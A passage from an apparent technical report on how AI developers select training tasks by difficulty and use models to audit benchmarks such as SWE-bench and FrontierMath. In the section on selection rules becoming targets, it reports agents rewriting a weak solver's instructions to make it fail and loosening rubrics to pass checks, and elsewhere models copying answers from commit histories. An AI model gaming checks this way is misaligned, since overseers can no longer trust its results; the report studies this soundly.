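In the PPO runs, the extra attempts needed for selection lengthened a step from 220 to 280 seconds, so a 2.5-fold saving in steps cuts the total time roughly in half. Final scores improve modestly, by about two or three points.

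Selection can also run out of useful questions. As the VinePPO model approached 95% accuracy on its school mathematics training questions, Foster and colleagues had to double the pool of candidate questions to find enough that it still sometimes got wrong. Its accuracy on new questions stayed below 60%, so much of what it had learned didn't transfer. When they applied the method to a model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, they found plenty of questions with high learnability, but training on them barely improved its scores.

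Larger projects have adopted simpler versions of the idea. According to Foster and colleagues, the open training system DAPO drops questions on which all attempts succeed or all fail, and Meta removed questions with no training signal when it built Llama 4. These filters avoid wasted computing but aren't designed to select the most instructive tasks.

### Two older forms of adversarial selection

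In 2018, Zellers and colleagues introduced adversarial filtering, which uses models to find difficult test items. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a version that needs less computation, AFLite, and applied it to a large set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. AFLite represents each puzzle as a list of numbers and trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the puzzles. If the classifiers can reliably predict a puzzle's answer, AFLite removes the puzzle, because its wording probably gives the answer away. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) showed that AFLite can remove items containing clues that researchers hadn't known about. Such filtering makes a benchmark harder to pass by shortcuts, but it doesn't check whether a model can learn from the remaining items.

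Work on simulated environments dealt with that problem more directly. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained agents to find their way through mazes that another program designed. Random designs rarely contained interesting walls. A designer rewarded only for making the agent fail learned to put the goal where no agent could reach it. They therefore added a second agent, the antagonist, and rewarded the designer for regret:

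regret = antagonist's reward − trained agent's reward

In an impossible maze, both agents get zero reward, so the designer does too. The designer gets the most reward from a maze that the antagonist can solve and the trained agent can't. As the trained agent masters the simpler mazes, the designer has to produce harder ones. In practice, Dennis and colleagues subtract the trained agent's average reward from the antagonist's best, which makes the estimate less noisy.

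### Autodata and the gap between two solvers

Meta's *Autodata* applies a similar comparison to language models. Its main agent directs four others. A challenger reads a source document and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric. A weak solver and a strong solver attempt the question. A judge scores their answers, and the main agent uses the judge's report to tell the challenger what to change. The weak solver is the target model, and the strong solver can be the same model with more computing time or extra information.

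In the main experiment, the source documents were computer science papers. Moonshot's Kimi model served as main agent, challenger and judge. The solvers were two Qwen3.5 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 397 billion, and each made three attempts. In the version that Meta described in April 2026, a question had to pass all of these tests:

- The weak solver averaged no more than 65% on the rubric, with no attempt above 75% and none at zero.
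- The strong solver averaged at least 60% but less than 95%.
- The strong solver's average was at least 20 percentage points higher.
- A separate check found that the context didn't reveal the answer, the question required reasoning, and the rubric was sound.

The lower limit on the strong solver's score removes questions that nobody can answer, and the ban on zero scores for the weak solver removes some that it can't learn from yet.

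In a paper dated July 2026, Meta reported newer experiments with somewhat stricter thresholds: at least 65% for the strong solver and less than 50% for the weak one, with the same minimum gap. For comparison, the researchers also asked Kimi for questions in the ordinary way, with step-by-step reasoning but without testing them on the solvers:

| | April | July |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary questions: weak solver | 71.4% | 67.7% |
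| Ordinary questions: strong solver | 73.3% | 69.6% |
| Gap | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Selected questions: weak solver | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Selected questions: strong solver | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| Gap | 34 points | 31.4 points |
| Accepted questions | 2,117 | about 2,800 |

Both versions started with more than 10,000 papers. The July pipeline needed an average of 6.6 rounds for each accepted question. In a sample of 880 rounds before acceptance, 80% of failures were questions too easy for the weak solver, and 13% were questions the strong solver couldn't answer reliably. The challenger usually began with a general question about the paper and moved on to particular steps in an algorithm or the reasons for a design choice. A final check then removed more than half of the accepted questions, leaving about 1,300.

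The wider gap isn't strong evidence that the questions are better, because the pipeline rejects any question with a gap below 20 points. Training results are more informative. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,300 questions of each kind, then tested it on 100 held-out questions of each kind:

| Model | Ordinary test questions | Selected test questions |
|---|---:|---:|
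| Before this training | 63.0% | 36.6% |
| Trained on ordinary questions | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Trained on selected questions | 77.4% | 63.2% |

Training on selected questions worked better even on the ordinary test, where the model trained on ordinary questions should have had the advantage. Kimi wrote the questions, supplied the training rewards and graded the tests, so the models may have learned some of Kimi's preferences as well as computer science. But both training runs used the same judge, so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than either score alone. Both methods also used the same number of questions, but each selected question required several rounds of writing and testing. The same computing could have produced many more ordinary questions.

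### When the selection rule becomes a target

Meta's researchers also automated improvements to the agent itself. An outer loop reads transcripts from the question-writing process, looks for recurring failures and edits the agent's instructions. It then tries the new version on other papers and keeps it if more questions meet the selection rule. It kept 126 of 233 edits. In April, Meta reported that the share of questions meeting the rule had risen from 12.8% to 42.4%. In July, it reported a rise from 62.1% to 79.6%, with a limit of six hours per session. The two starting points differ too much to combine the results into one improvement from 12.8% to 79.6%.

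Some of the edits look sensible. One banned background information that a solver could simply rephrase as its answer, and another fixed the format of the rubrics. A third required every question to depend on something specific to the paper. This stops a weak model from scoring well with general remarks, but it could also lead the challenger to ask about details useful only to someone who has read that paper. *Autodata* acknowledges that some of its questions and rubrics were too closely tied to specific experimental numbers.

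The outer loop also removed all the rubric criteria that deducted points for errors. These had often misfired and lowered the strong solver's score, so removing them helped more questions meet the rule. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on rubrics that mostly list things to include produced longer answers with more false claims. An edit can therefore raise the pass rate while making the questions worse for training. The 79.6% figure is the share of questions that separated the two solvers, and it doesn't measure how much the weak solver would learn from them.

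Some agents also cheated more directly by changing the weak solver's instructions to tell it to be weak. This widened the gap without making the question any harder, and a selector that used only the scores would have accepted the question. The researchers reduced the problem by giving the agents less freedom. A safer design would prevent the question-writing agent from editing the solvers' instructions or the scoring program.

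### Law and mathematics

When the researchers moved from computer science to law, ordinary prompting produced questions that were too hard. The weak solver averaged 15.9% and the strong one 71.7%. Most of these questions would have met the computer science thresholds because the gap between the solvers was so large. But on many of them, four or five of the weak solver's five attempts scored zero, so there was almost no difference in scores for GRPO to use.

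They replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that reads all the attempts and decides whether the question would make good training data. It looks at the spread of the weak solver's scores and tries to distinguish poor reasoning from missing knowledge. If it is unsure, it requests another version. It also checks whether the challenger has raised the weak solver's score by loosening the rubric.

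Accepted questions took an average of five rounds. The weak solver's average score rose to 28.3%, while the strong solver's hardly changed, at 69.8%. The gap between them narrowed from 55.8 to 41.5 points, but the typical spread among the weak solver's attempts at the same question rose from 7.9 to 12.6 points. A selector that only maximised the gap would have moved the questions in the wrong direction.

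Training on the resulting 2,800 questions again worked better than training on ordinary ones. On PRBench-Legal, a benchmark of legal questions with expert-written rubrics, the small model scored 28.0% before training, 37.7% after training on ordinary questions and 44.1% after training on selected ones. The 397-billion-parameter model scored 40.4% without extra training. This is stronger evidence than the computer science result because GPT-5, which graded these answers, had no part in writing the training data or assigning rewards.

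This result doesn't show that the small model had become better than the other model at legal work. The agents' instructions described PRBench, included both models' scores on it and specified that questions should resemble its users' queries. The loop also shortened the questions from an average of about 1,570 characters to 900, closer to the length of PRBench questions. Some of the advantage over ordinary questions may therefore come from practice with PRBench's format.

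In mathematics and physics, the rule was simpler because answers were either right or wrong. A question was selected if the weak solver succeeded in at most one of four attempts and the strong solver succeeded in at least three. The gains were much smaller. On the Principia benchmark, which draws on existing human-labelled problems, the small model scored 50.4% before training, 51.1% after training on 9,000 ordinary questions and 51.5% after training on 9,000 selected ones. Training on both sets together gave 51.2%.

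Much of the improvement came from shorter reasoning. Before training, many of the model's answers hit the 65,536-token limit before reaching a conclusion. On the selected validation questions, about 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right had previously been cut off. Finishing within the limit is useful, but it isn't the same as learning to solve harder mathematics.

### Training the task writer

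Autodata improves its challenger by changing the challenger's instructions. Self-play systems instead train both the task writer and the solver with reinforcement learning, which changes their weights. One role writes a task, the other attempts it, and each gets a reward. The name comes from programs that learned games by playing against themselves.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to both set problems and solve them. The model writes small Python programs with inputs, and Python runs them to get the outputs. The model then has to work out one missing part: the output, an input that would give that output, or the program itself. For example, it might be given a program that sorts a list and have to find a list that would produce a particular result. Any input that works counts as correct.

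Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs without errors, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice. The solver then attempts the task several times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the task writer's reward is 1 − *s*, or 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail.

This rule appears to favour almost impossible tasks. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved four times earns only 0.5. But the task writer can't choose how many attempts will succeed. If the true success rate is *p*, its expected reward from *n* attempts is

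(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

The second term removes cases where every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest when the true success rate is about 26%. A task with a 1% success rate usually earns nothing because the solver fails all eight attempts. With 64 attempts, the expected reward is highest at a success rate of about 6%, so the number of attempts partly determines how hard the tasks become.

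Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that returned its own input. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's score from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated questions. The gains were larger for a 14-billion-parameter model and smaller for one with 3 billion. A Llama model, however, gained less from the method than from training on existing mathematics questions.

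The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from large amounts of human writing and code, and people had designed the three kinds of task. Zhao and colleagues found that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, so people still need to check what a model is learning even when it trains without human-written tasks.

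Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained separate copies of a model as challenger and solver. The method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average by 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.5 on general reasoning. It doesn't need a program that knows the right answer. The solver attempts each question repeatedly, and its most common answer serves as the label. As *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) sets out the rule, the challenger's reward is

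1 − 2 × |m − ½|

where *m* is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. This measures uncertainty and says nothing directly about correctness. A question with two equally tempting wrong answers could earn the maximum reward, and the solver would then train on a wrong label.

Several systems from 2026 are designed to stop the task writer from exploiting its reward. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that a writer rewarded for medium difficulty often produces badly specified or unsolvable tasks, so it rewards the writer only for tasks that pass a quality check. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, also gives no reward for invalid tasks. It estimates a task's difficulty from eight attempts, then trains the solver on fresh attempts.

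A valid task can still add little. *J-Zero* (2026), in which the judge improves along with the challenger and solver, warns that a challenger rewarded only for difficulty may write near-duplicates. The challenger's reward therefore includes a term that discourages repetition. *SCOPE* (2026) has the challenger write tasks from documents. Without quality checks, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks that were unrelated to the document but still earned a reward.

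Other successors change what counts as a useful task. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards questions on which several solvers disagree, which makes the system less dependent on one model's uncertainty. *CompassPlay* (2026) bases the writer's reward on where a task moves the solver during training. This is closer to what developers want, since a task can be difficult without improving the solver on anything else. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train a challenger. It leaves the generator unchanged and samples its tasks with a probability that rises exponentially with their challenge scores. This saves a training stage but limits selection to the kinds of task the generator already produces.

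### Tasks a model can solve only with help

Developers can also look for tasks that a model fails alone but solves with help. In *Expanding the Capability Frontier of LLM Agents with ZPD-Guided Data Synthesis*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2026) borrow this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can do only with guidance. The help they give the model is mainly tools for searching, browsing and running code.

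The pipeline starts with a million public documents and combines related passages from different sources into questions. An agent makes each question harder by adding background knowledge, abstract concepts or calculations. A DeepSeek model without tools then tries to answer. If it succeeds, the question goes into a set for further pretraining. If it fails, a newer DeepSeek model with tools makes three attempts. If any attempt is correct, the question goes into the post-training set. Otherwise, human experts decide whether the question is faulty or just very hard. A final filter removes questions that are too similar to those already in the set.

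Requiring one success in three attempts keeps harder questions for training, but it is lenient. An agent with a 20% chance of answering correctly would pass 49% of the time. Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule for their benchmark, which makes it a more dependable test. A model must fail all three attempts without tools and succeed in all three with them. An agent with a 20% chance of answering correctly with tools would succeed in all three less than 1% of the time.

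After training on 50 billion tokens from the easier material and 12,000 transcripts of successful attempts at the harder questions, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 28.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert questions. But a DeepSeek model had determined which questions were hard, so the selection wasn't tailored to the Qwen model, and some questions may have been too easy or too difficult for it.

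### What selection gets wrong

A model's success rate doesn't show why it fails. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin came up heads or tails. The model will be right about half the time, so the question has the highest possible learnability even though there is nothing to learn. Ambiguous questions can have the same effect. If the date-parsing tests require a format that the instruction doesn't mention, and three of eight attempts happen to use it, the pass rate is 37.5%, just as in the original example. The selector then rates the task highly, and training on it teaches the model to guess the unstated format.

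Mislabelled questions are less of a problem when no attempt matches the wrong answer in the key, because the pass rate is then zero and the filter drops the question. Multiple-choice questions are more dangerous because a model that makes occasional mistakes will sometimes choose the option wrongly marked as correct. The question then looks hard but learnable, and reinforcement learning rewards the mistakes. Faulty questions also tend to make up a larger share of a model's failures than of the whole set, so selecting for failures brings more of them into training.

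Chance is another source of error. Autodata's rule requires the weak solver to answer a mathematics question correctly at most once in four attempts, and the strong solver at least three times in four. A question that each solver gets right half the time would pass about 10% of the time. An agent that tried seven such questions would have about an even chance of finding one that passes, even though neither solver is better at any of them.

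Autodata's results offer some evidence that this matters in practice. When the pipeline accepted each mathematics question, the weak solver had succeeded in at most 25% of its attempts at that question. On held-out questions from the same set, the untrained model later averaged 52.4% over eight attempts. Different limits on time or answer length could explain part of the difference, especially since the pipeline may count an empty answer as a failure. But selecting questions that the solver happened to fail by chance would produce the same pattern. Scores on the computer science questions didn't rise on retesting, perhaps because they came from rubrics with about 13 criteria instead of a single right-or-wrong verdict.

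Selection can also narrow what the model learns. If the target model is bad at one unusual kind of date conversion, a selector can find a thousand versions of that task and neglect everything else. Each task may be in the right difficulty range even though the set as a whole is poor. Learnability doesn't measure whether a weakness matters to users, so someone still has to decide how much of the training set should address it.

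### Safeguards and their limits

Requiring a strong solver to succeed removes most impossible questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining questions are sound. In the ambiguous date task, a larger model might choose the expected format more often because it has seen more code that uses it. The gap between the solvers would then reflect familiarity with a convention. A strong solver can also answer a question about a research paper because it remembers the paper. If the weak solver never produces the answer, it may be unable to learn it through reinforcement learning. Reading the solvers' answers, as Autodata's legal judge does, helps distinguish missing knowledge from poor reasoning, though this relies on another model's judgement.

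A company training a small model can use a larger one as the strong solver, but a company training the best model available has no stronger model to use. It can instead give the same model tools, more time or the reference solution. For the date-parsing task, the helped version might receive a list of dates that fail. If it succeeds, the model can do the work with better information. A task it fails even with help will drop out of the training set unless a person examines it, so the most valuable new tasks may need the most human attention. Chen and colleagues send such questions to human experts to avoid losing them.

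A simpler safeguard against luck is to select tasks with one set of attempts and confirm their difficulty with another. If the question that both solvers answer correctly half the time had to pass Autodata's mathematics rule twice, its chance of acceptance would fall from about 10% to about 1%. The second test takes another eight attempts for each question that passes the first, and it will discard some good questions.

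Difficulty has to be measured again as the model learns, because a task with a 30% success rate at the beginning of training may reach 95% a few hundred steps later. LILO therefore estimates learnability at every step. Foster and colleagues found that when they kept a store of good questions and refreshed it only occasionally, the model overfit severely, doing well on the training questions but not on new ones. Autodata's questions match the weak solver as it was before training, so a long training run would eventually need new ones.

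Developers can limit the narrowing effect by removing near-duplicates and reserving part of each batch for tasks chosen at random. Foster and colleagues trained only on highly learnable tasks, but they built on an earlier robotics method that also included random ones. Developers can also test the model on held-out tasks from a different source. If it improves on the selected tasks but not on the held-out ones, the selector has probably found a weakness that is easy to train away but matters little elsewhere.

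## Models as checkers of benchmarks

Held-out tasks can show whether new training data worked only if the tasks are sound. Teams use benchmark scores to choose which data recipe to keep, and they use the failures behind the scores to help decide what data to make next. If a benchmark marks correct work as wrong, a team may drop a good recipe or spend weeks on a weakness the model doesn't have. Developers have therefore begun to use models to check benchmarks. In 2026 these checks helped uncover faults in a large share of the tasks in some well-known benchmarks, including benchmarks that experts had already reviewed.

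### How a test item breaks

A benchmark item can have the wrong answer in its key. A 2024 re-annotation of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, found this and other kinds of error in 6.49% of the items, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026).

In coding benchmarks, tests can reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a task about a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the instruction. A model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails with an import error.

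The instruction can also omit part of what the tests check. Another task in the same benchmark comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The instruction describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the described bug and still fail.

Sometimes two parts of a benchmark item contradict each other. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a data-analysis task whose instruction names one file while the reference solution reads another. In a second task, the instruction specifies molecules in a chemical notation, but the grader checks for drug names. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review. Tu and colleagues suspect that task authors know their own solution so well that they don't notice what the instruction leaves out.

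Even a benchmark item without flaws loses its value if its answer leaks into training data, because a model can then answer it from memory. Agents that prepare training data can cause such leaks, as some did in PostTrainBench, a benchmark of automated post-training.

Finally, tests can pass incorrect solutions. METR (2026) had four software project maintainers review patches that SWE-bench Verified's grader had passed, and concluded that many would not be merged. Maintainers also reject working code for reasons such as style, so the rejected patches weren't all wrong. A data team is unlikely to notice lenient tests, because people investigate failures much more often than successes.

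### Why broken items matter more as scores rise

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and 50 of them are broken in such a way that no model ever passes them. A model that solves 80% of the 950 sound items fails 190 of them as well as the 50 broken ones. Broken items are then 50 of its 240 failures, or 21%. A later model that solves 98% of the sound items fails only 19 of them, so broken items make up 50 of its 69 failures, or about 72%. In general, the share is

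b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

where b is the share of items that are broken and s is the share of sound items that the model solves.

| Sound items solved | Reported score | Failures | Share of failures that are broken items |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 47.5% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 145 | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 69 | 72% |

About one in ten of the weakest model's failures is on a broken item, compared with about seven in ten of the strongest model's. A data generator that wrote new tasks from the strongest model's failures would mostly train the model to satisfy faulty tests.

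### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three people judging each one, and kept 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, there were 93 reviewers, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were still faulty. Epoch AI called that rate "relatively low" at the time but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

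By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests, OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. In February, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults. In 35.5% the tests required a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked functions that weren't in the instruction, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. In this part of the audit, OpenAI used the model's attempts only to select the problems, and people judged them.

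About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. Nobody rechecked the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Few of them can be impossible, though some may have tests that are too lenient. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs that answers had leaked.

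OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew that advice in July. Frontier models had gone from passing 23.3% of the 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Models did much more of the work this time. An automated filter read each task's instruction and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision on each task, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. Their review put the number of broken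 tasks at 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

The two results are close enough to suggest that agents with one researcher can do most of what a large team of engineers does. But both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither measures how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445. The agents also seem to have been weakest on lenient tests. Engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

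Models can pass some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If the engineers were right, 482 of the 731 tasks aren't broken. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those must be broken. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement. The worked example above is therefore simplified, because real benchmarks have faults that raise scores as well as faults that lower them.

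### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI estimated when the collection came out that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer or a faulty checking program. In a notice of 11 May 2026 on the page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were correct and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

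The corrected version appeared a month later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose, while their ranking stayed similar.

Models did the first search here and people reviewed what they found. Epoch AI's announcements don't include how many flags the reviewers rejected, or how many errors people found that the models had missed, so we can't judge the models' accuracy from the audit. Errors turned up in six times as many problems as Epoch AI had first expected. The low early estimate is easier to understand if models initially failed most of the problems, since a failure caused by a flawed problem wouldn't have stood out.

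### Looking for leaked answers

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, GPT-5 received the ID, the instruction, the reference solution and the tests. It then had 15 turns to question the other model and get it to reveal details, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge rated how much new information the other model had revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

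All three models reproduced parts of some solutions. Gemini, given only an identification number, recited details of the instruction and the exact change to the code, including line numbers. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training. But we can't tell from this how many points that gained them, because a model may remember a solution it could have worked out anyway.

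*BenchMarker* (2026) is a toolkit for checking multiple-choice questions. To detect leaked questions, it searches the web for each one and has a model read the results. With Google's search service and GPT-5, 86% of the questions it reported as leaked were online, but it missed many others, partly because the service returns fewer pages than the public search engine. Finding a question online shows only that a model could have trained on it.

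Hidden problems allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see many of its problems and solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the hidden ones in the three easier tiers. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the hidden ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The hardest tier had only 20 hidden problems, so each one moved the score by 5 points, and a comparison this small would not detect a modest advantage from leakage.

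Dates can rule out some leaks of answers into training data. Epoch AI also tests models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As of 29 October 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff among the models it had evaluated was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of these problems.

A model can also look up an answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from projects' commit histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the later commit history and cuts off network access. This stops a model from looking up the solution, but not from recalling it.

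### An automated audit, step by step

Suppose the date-parsing task, in the version with the unstated date format, is now a benchmark item.

An audit can begin by having several models attempt an item and comparing their results with the key. If strong models repeatedly reach the same result and it differs from the key, either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses many models' answers to rank questions by how suspicious they look, so experts can check the most suspicious first. Once the answers exist, ranking about 1,000 questions takes a minute. On a set of school mathematics problems with known faults, the method did better than simple alternatives, but no single method found every invalid question. Most attempts at the date-parsing item would fail on the format alone, which would put it near the top of the list.

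A model then tries to show that the item is faulty. In Tu and colleagues' BenchGuard, the model receives the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and a description of the environment in one prompt. It works out what the instruction asks for, then checks whether the reference solution does that and whether the script measures it. It then looks for gaps in the instruction and for missing software or files, and merges findings that a single repair would fix. Each finding includes evidence, a severity and a confidence score, and the system drops findings with confidence below 0.3. Here the model should notice that the tests require a format that the instruction doesn't specify. Running five models over 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15, or under 30 cents a task.

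Reading the files may not be enough to tell whether the item is fair. If every other function in the library already returns dates in that format, a competent engineer would have followed the convention, and the item is fair. OpenAI's investigator agents therefore explore the surrounding code. They also run the tests. The most convincing proof of a fault is a solution that does everything the instruction asks and still fails them.

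Wang and colleagues' tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, can work from the task files alone or also read transcripts of earlier attempts. It found major faults in more tasks when it had transcripts. Audits without transcripts caught, on average, only 53% of the major faults found with them. They also found some problems that the transcript audits missed, so a careful team would run both kinds.

For mathematical proofs, a program can do the final check. In Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, which has no answer key, models submit proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Translating the original problem into Lean can still introduce errors. Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of the 68 problems, and it warns that mistakes may remain because its staff aren't Lean experts.

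Finally, a person decides whether the fault is real and whether to repair the item or remove it. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers had to form their own judgement before reading the automated analysis. Otherwise, a fluent explanation from a model might have convinced them of a fault that wasn't there.

### How often the checkers are right

Recall is the share of real faults an auditor finds, and precision is the share of its reported faults that are real. The table counts only exact matches. BixBench is a bioinformatics benchmark. The first three rows use Claude Opus 4.6.

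| Auditor and material | Compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 faults that maintainers had set out to fix | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, BixBench | 24 faults from expert revisions | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Tu and colleagues, BixBench | the same 24 faults | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks | manual review | – | 73% |
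| Wang and colleagues, 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified, using transcripts | manual review | – | 92% |

The precision figures in the first three rows are probably too low, because a real fault counts as a false alarm if it isn't on the experts' list. When Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers had not changed, about 73% were right. Recall is harder to estimate, since nobody has a complete list of the faults in a large benchmark. Combining five models raised BenchGuard's recall on BixBench to 83.3%, but it also produced more findings for an expert to sort through.

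Purely statistical methods do worse. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested signals from models' answer probabilities on 373 MMLU questions that experts had checked. Each signal caught between two and four of the nine questions the experts had found faulty. Nine is too few to estimate detection rates reliably, but the signals found far more faulty questions than random inspection would have.

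In the largest audit so far, Wang and colleagues ran their tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and report major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. If 73% of those reports are right, as in the manual check, the share falls to about 19%. This adjustment is crude because the manual check covered only 12 benchmarks and counted faults, whereas the 25.7% figure counts tasks. It also ignores the faults that the tool missed.

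Precision also depends on which items the auditor examines. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of broken items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It would flag 40 broken items and 95 sound ones across the whole benchmark of 1,000 items, a precision of 30%. If it checked only the 69 failures of the strongest model in the earlier example, it would flag the same 40 broken items and about two sound ones, a precision of 95%. This is a good reason to begin with the failures of strong models, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

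Auditing only failures also biases the result, because it catches the faults that lowered scores but misses the lenient tests and leaked answers that raised them. Correcting only the first kind makes every model look better, and some of the improvement may be undeserved.

### Hard items and interested auditors

A model may call a benchmark item faulty because the model can't solve it. The risk is greatest on the hardest benchmarks, where few people can say whether the model is right. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their tool had flagged, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise whether the removed tasks were broken or just difficult. Wang and colleagues tested whether the tool's extra findings from transcripts merely followed the agents' failures, and report that those findings did not. An outside group could test this further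 by giving the tool very hard items that experts have confirmed to be sound and counting how many it rejects.

The company that runs an audit may also have a stake in the result. A developer whose model has stopped improving on a benchmark would rather blame the benchmark. OpenAI's two audits both covered tests on which it reported its own models' scores. OpenAI also commissioned and owns the original FrontierMath questions, and has the solutions to all but a holdout set, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

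The main findings are still fairly credible. Anyone can open the diagram task and see that the tests import a function the instruction doesn't name. Wang and colleagues' tool also flagged both tasks OpenAI had singled out, without reading OpenAI's post. After the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had to withdraw its own recommendation, which was unflattering for the company. The conflict of interest matters more for borderline cases, where a reviewer has to decide whether a requirement was obvious enough to leave unstated.

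Wang and colleagues publish their findings for every task, so a rival developer can check whether an audit has removed items that its own model would have passed. Epoch AI can't publish its findings for every FrontierMath problem without leaking the problems. It has made only 12 of them public, so outsiders can't check most of the corrections.

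## Agents that run the whole data cycle

Judges, generators, selectors and checkers each take over one step of the data cycle. In 2026 several research groups gave a single agent most or all of the steps. Training a model and testing it is the most realistic way to judge such an agent, but the score depends on luck and the agent's skill at running training jobs as well as on the data. Other groups therefore kept the training fixed, or skipped it and judged the tasks directly.

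### Ten hours to train a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The agents received no training data or starter code, so they had to find or write the data, choose a training method and submit a trained model. The paper paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The rules banned training on test questions, changing the evaluation software and submitting a different model. A model judge checked for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

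The agents' models competed with the official versions of the same four models, which their developers had post-trained for general use. In the overall score, each benchmark has a weight proportional to

1 / (official models' score − base models' score)

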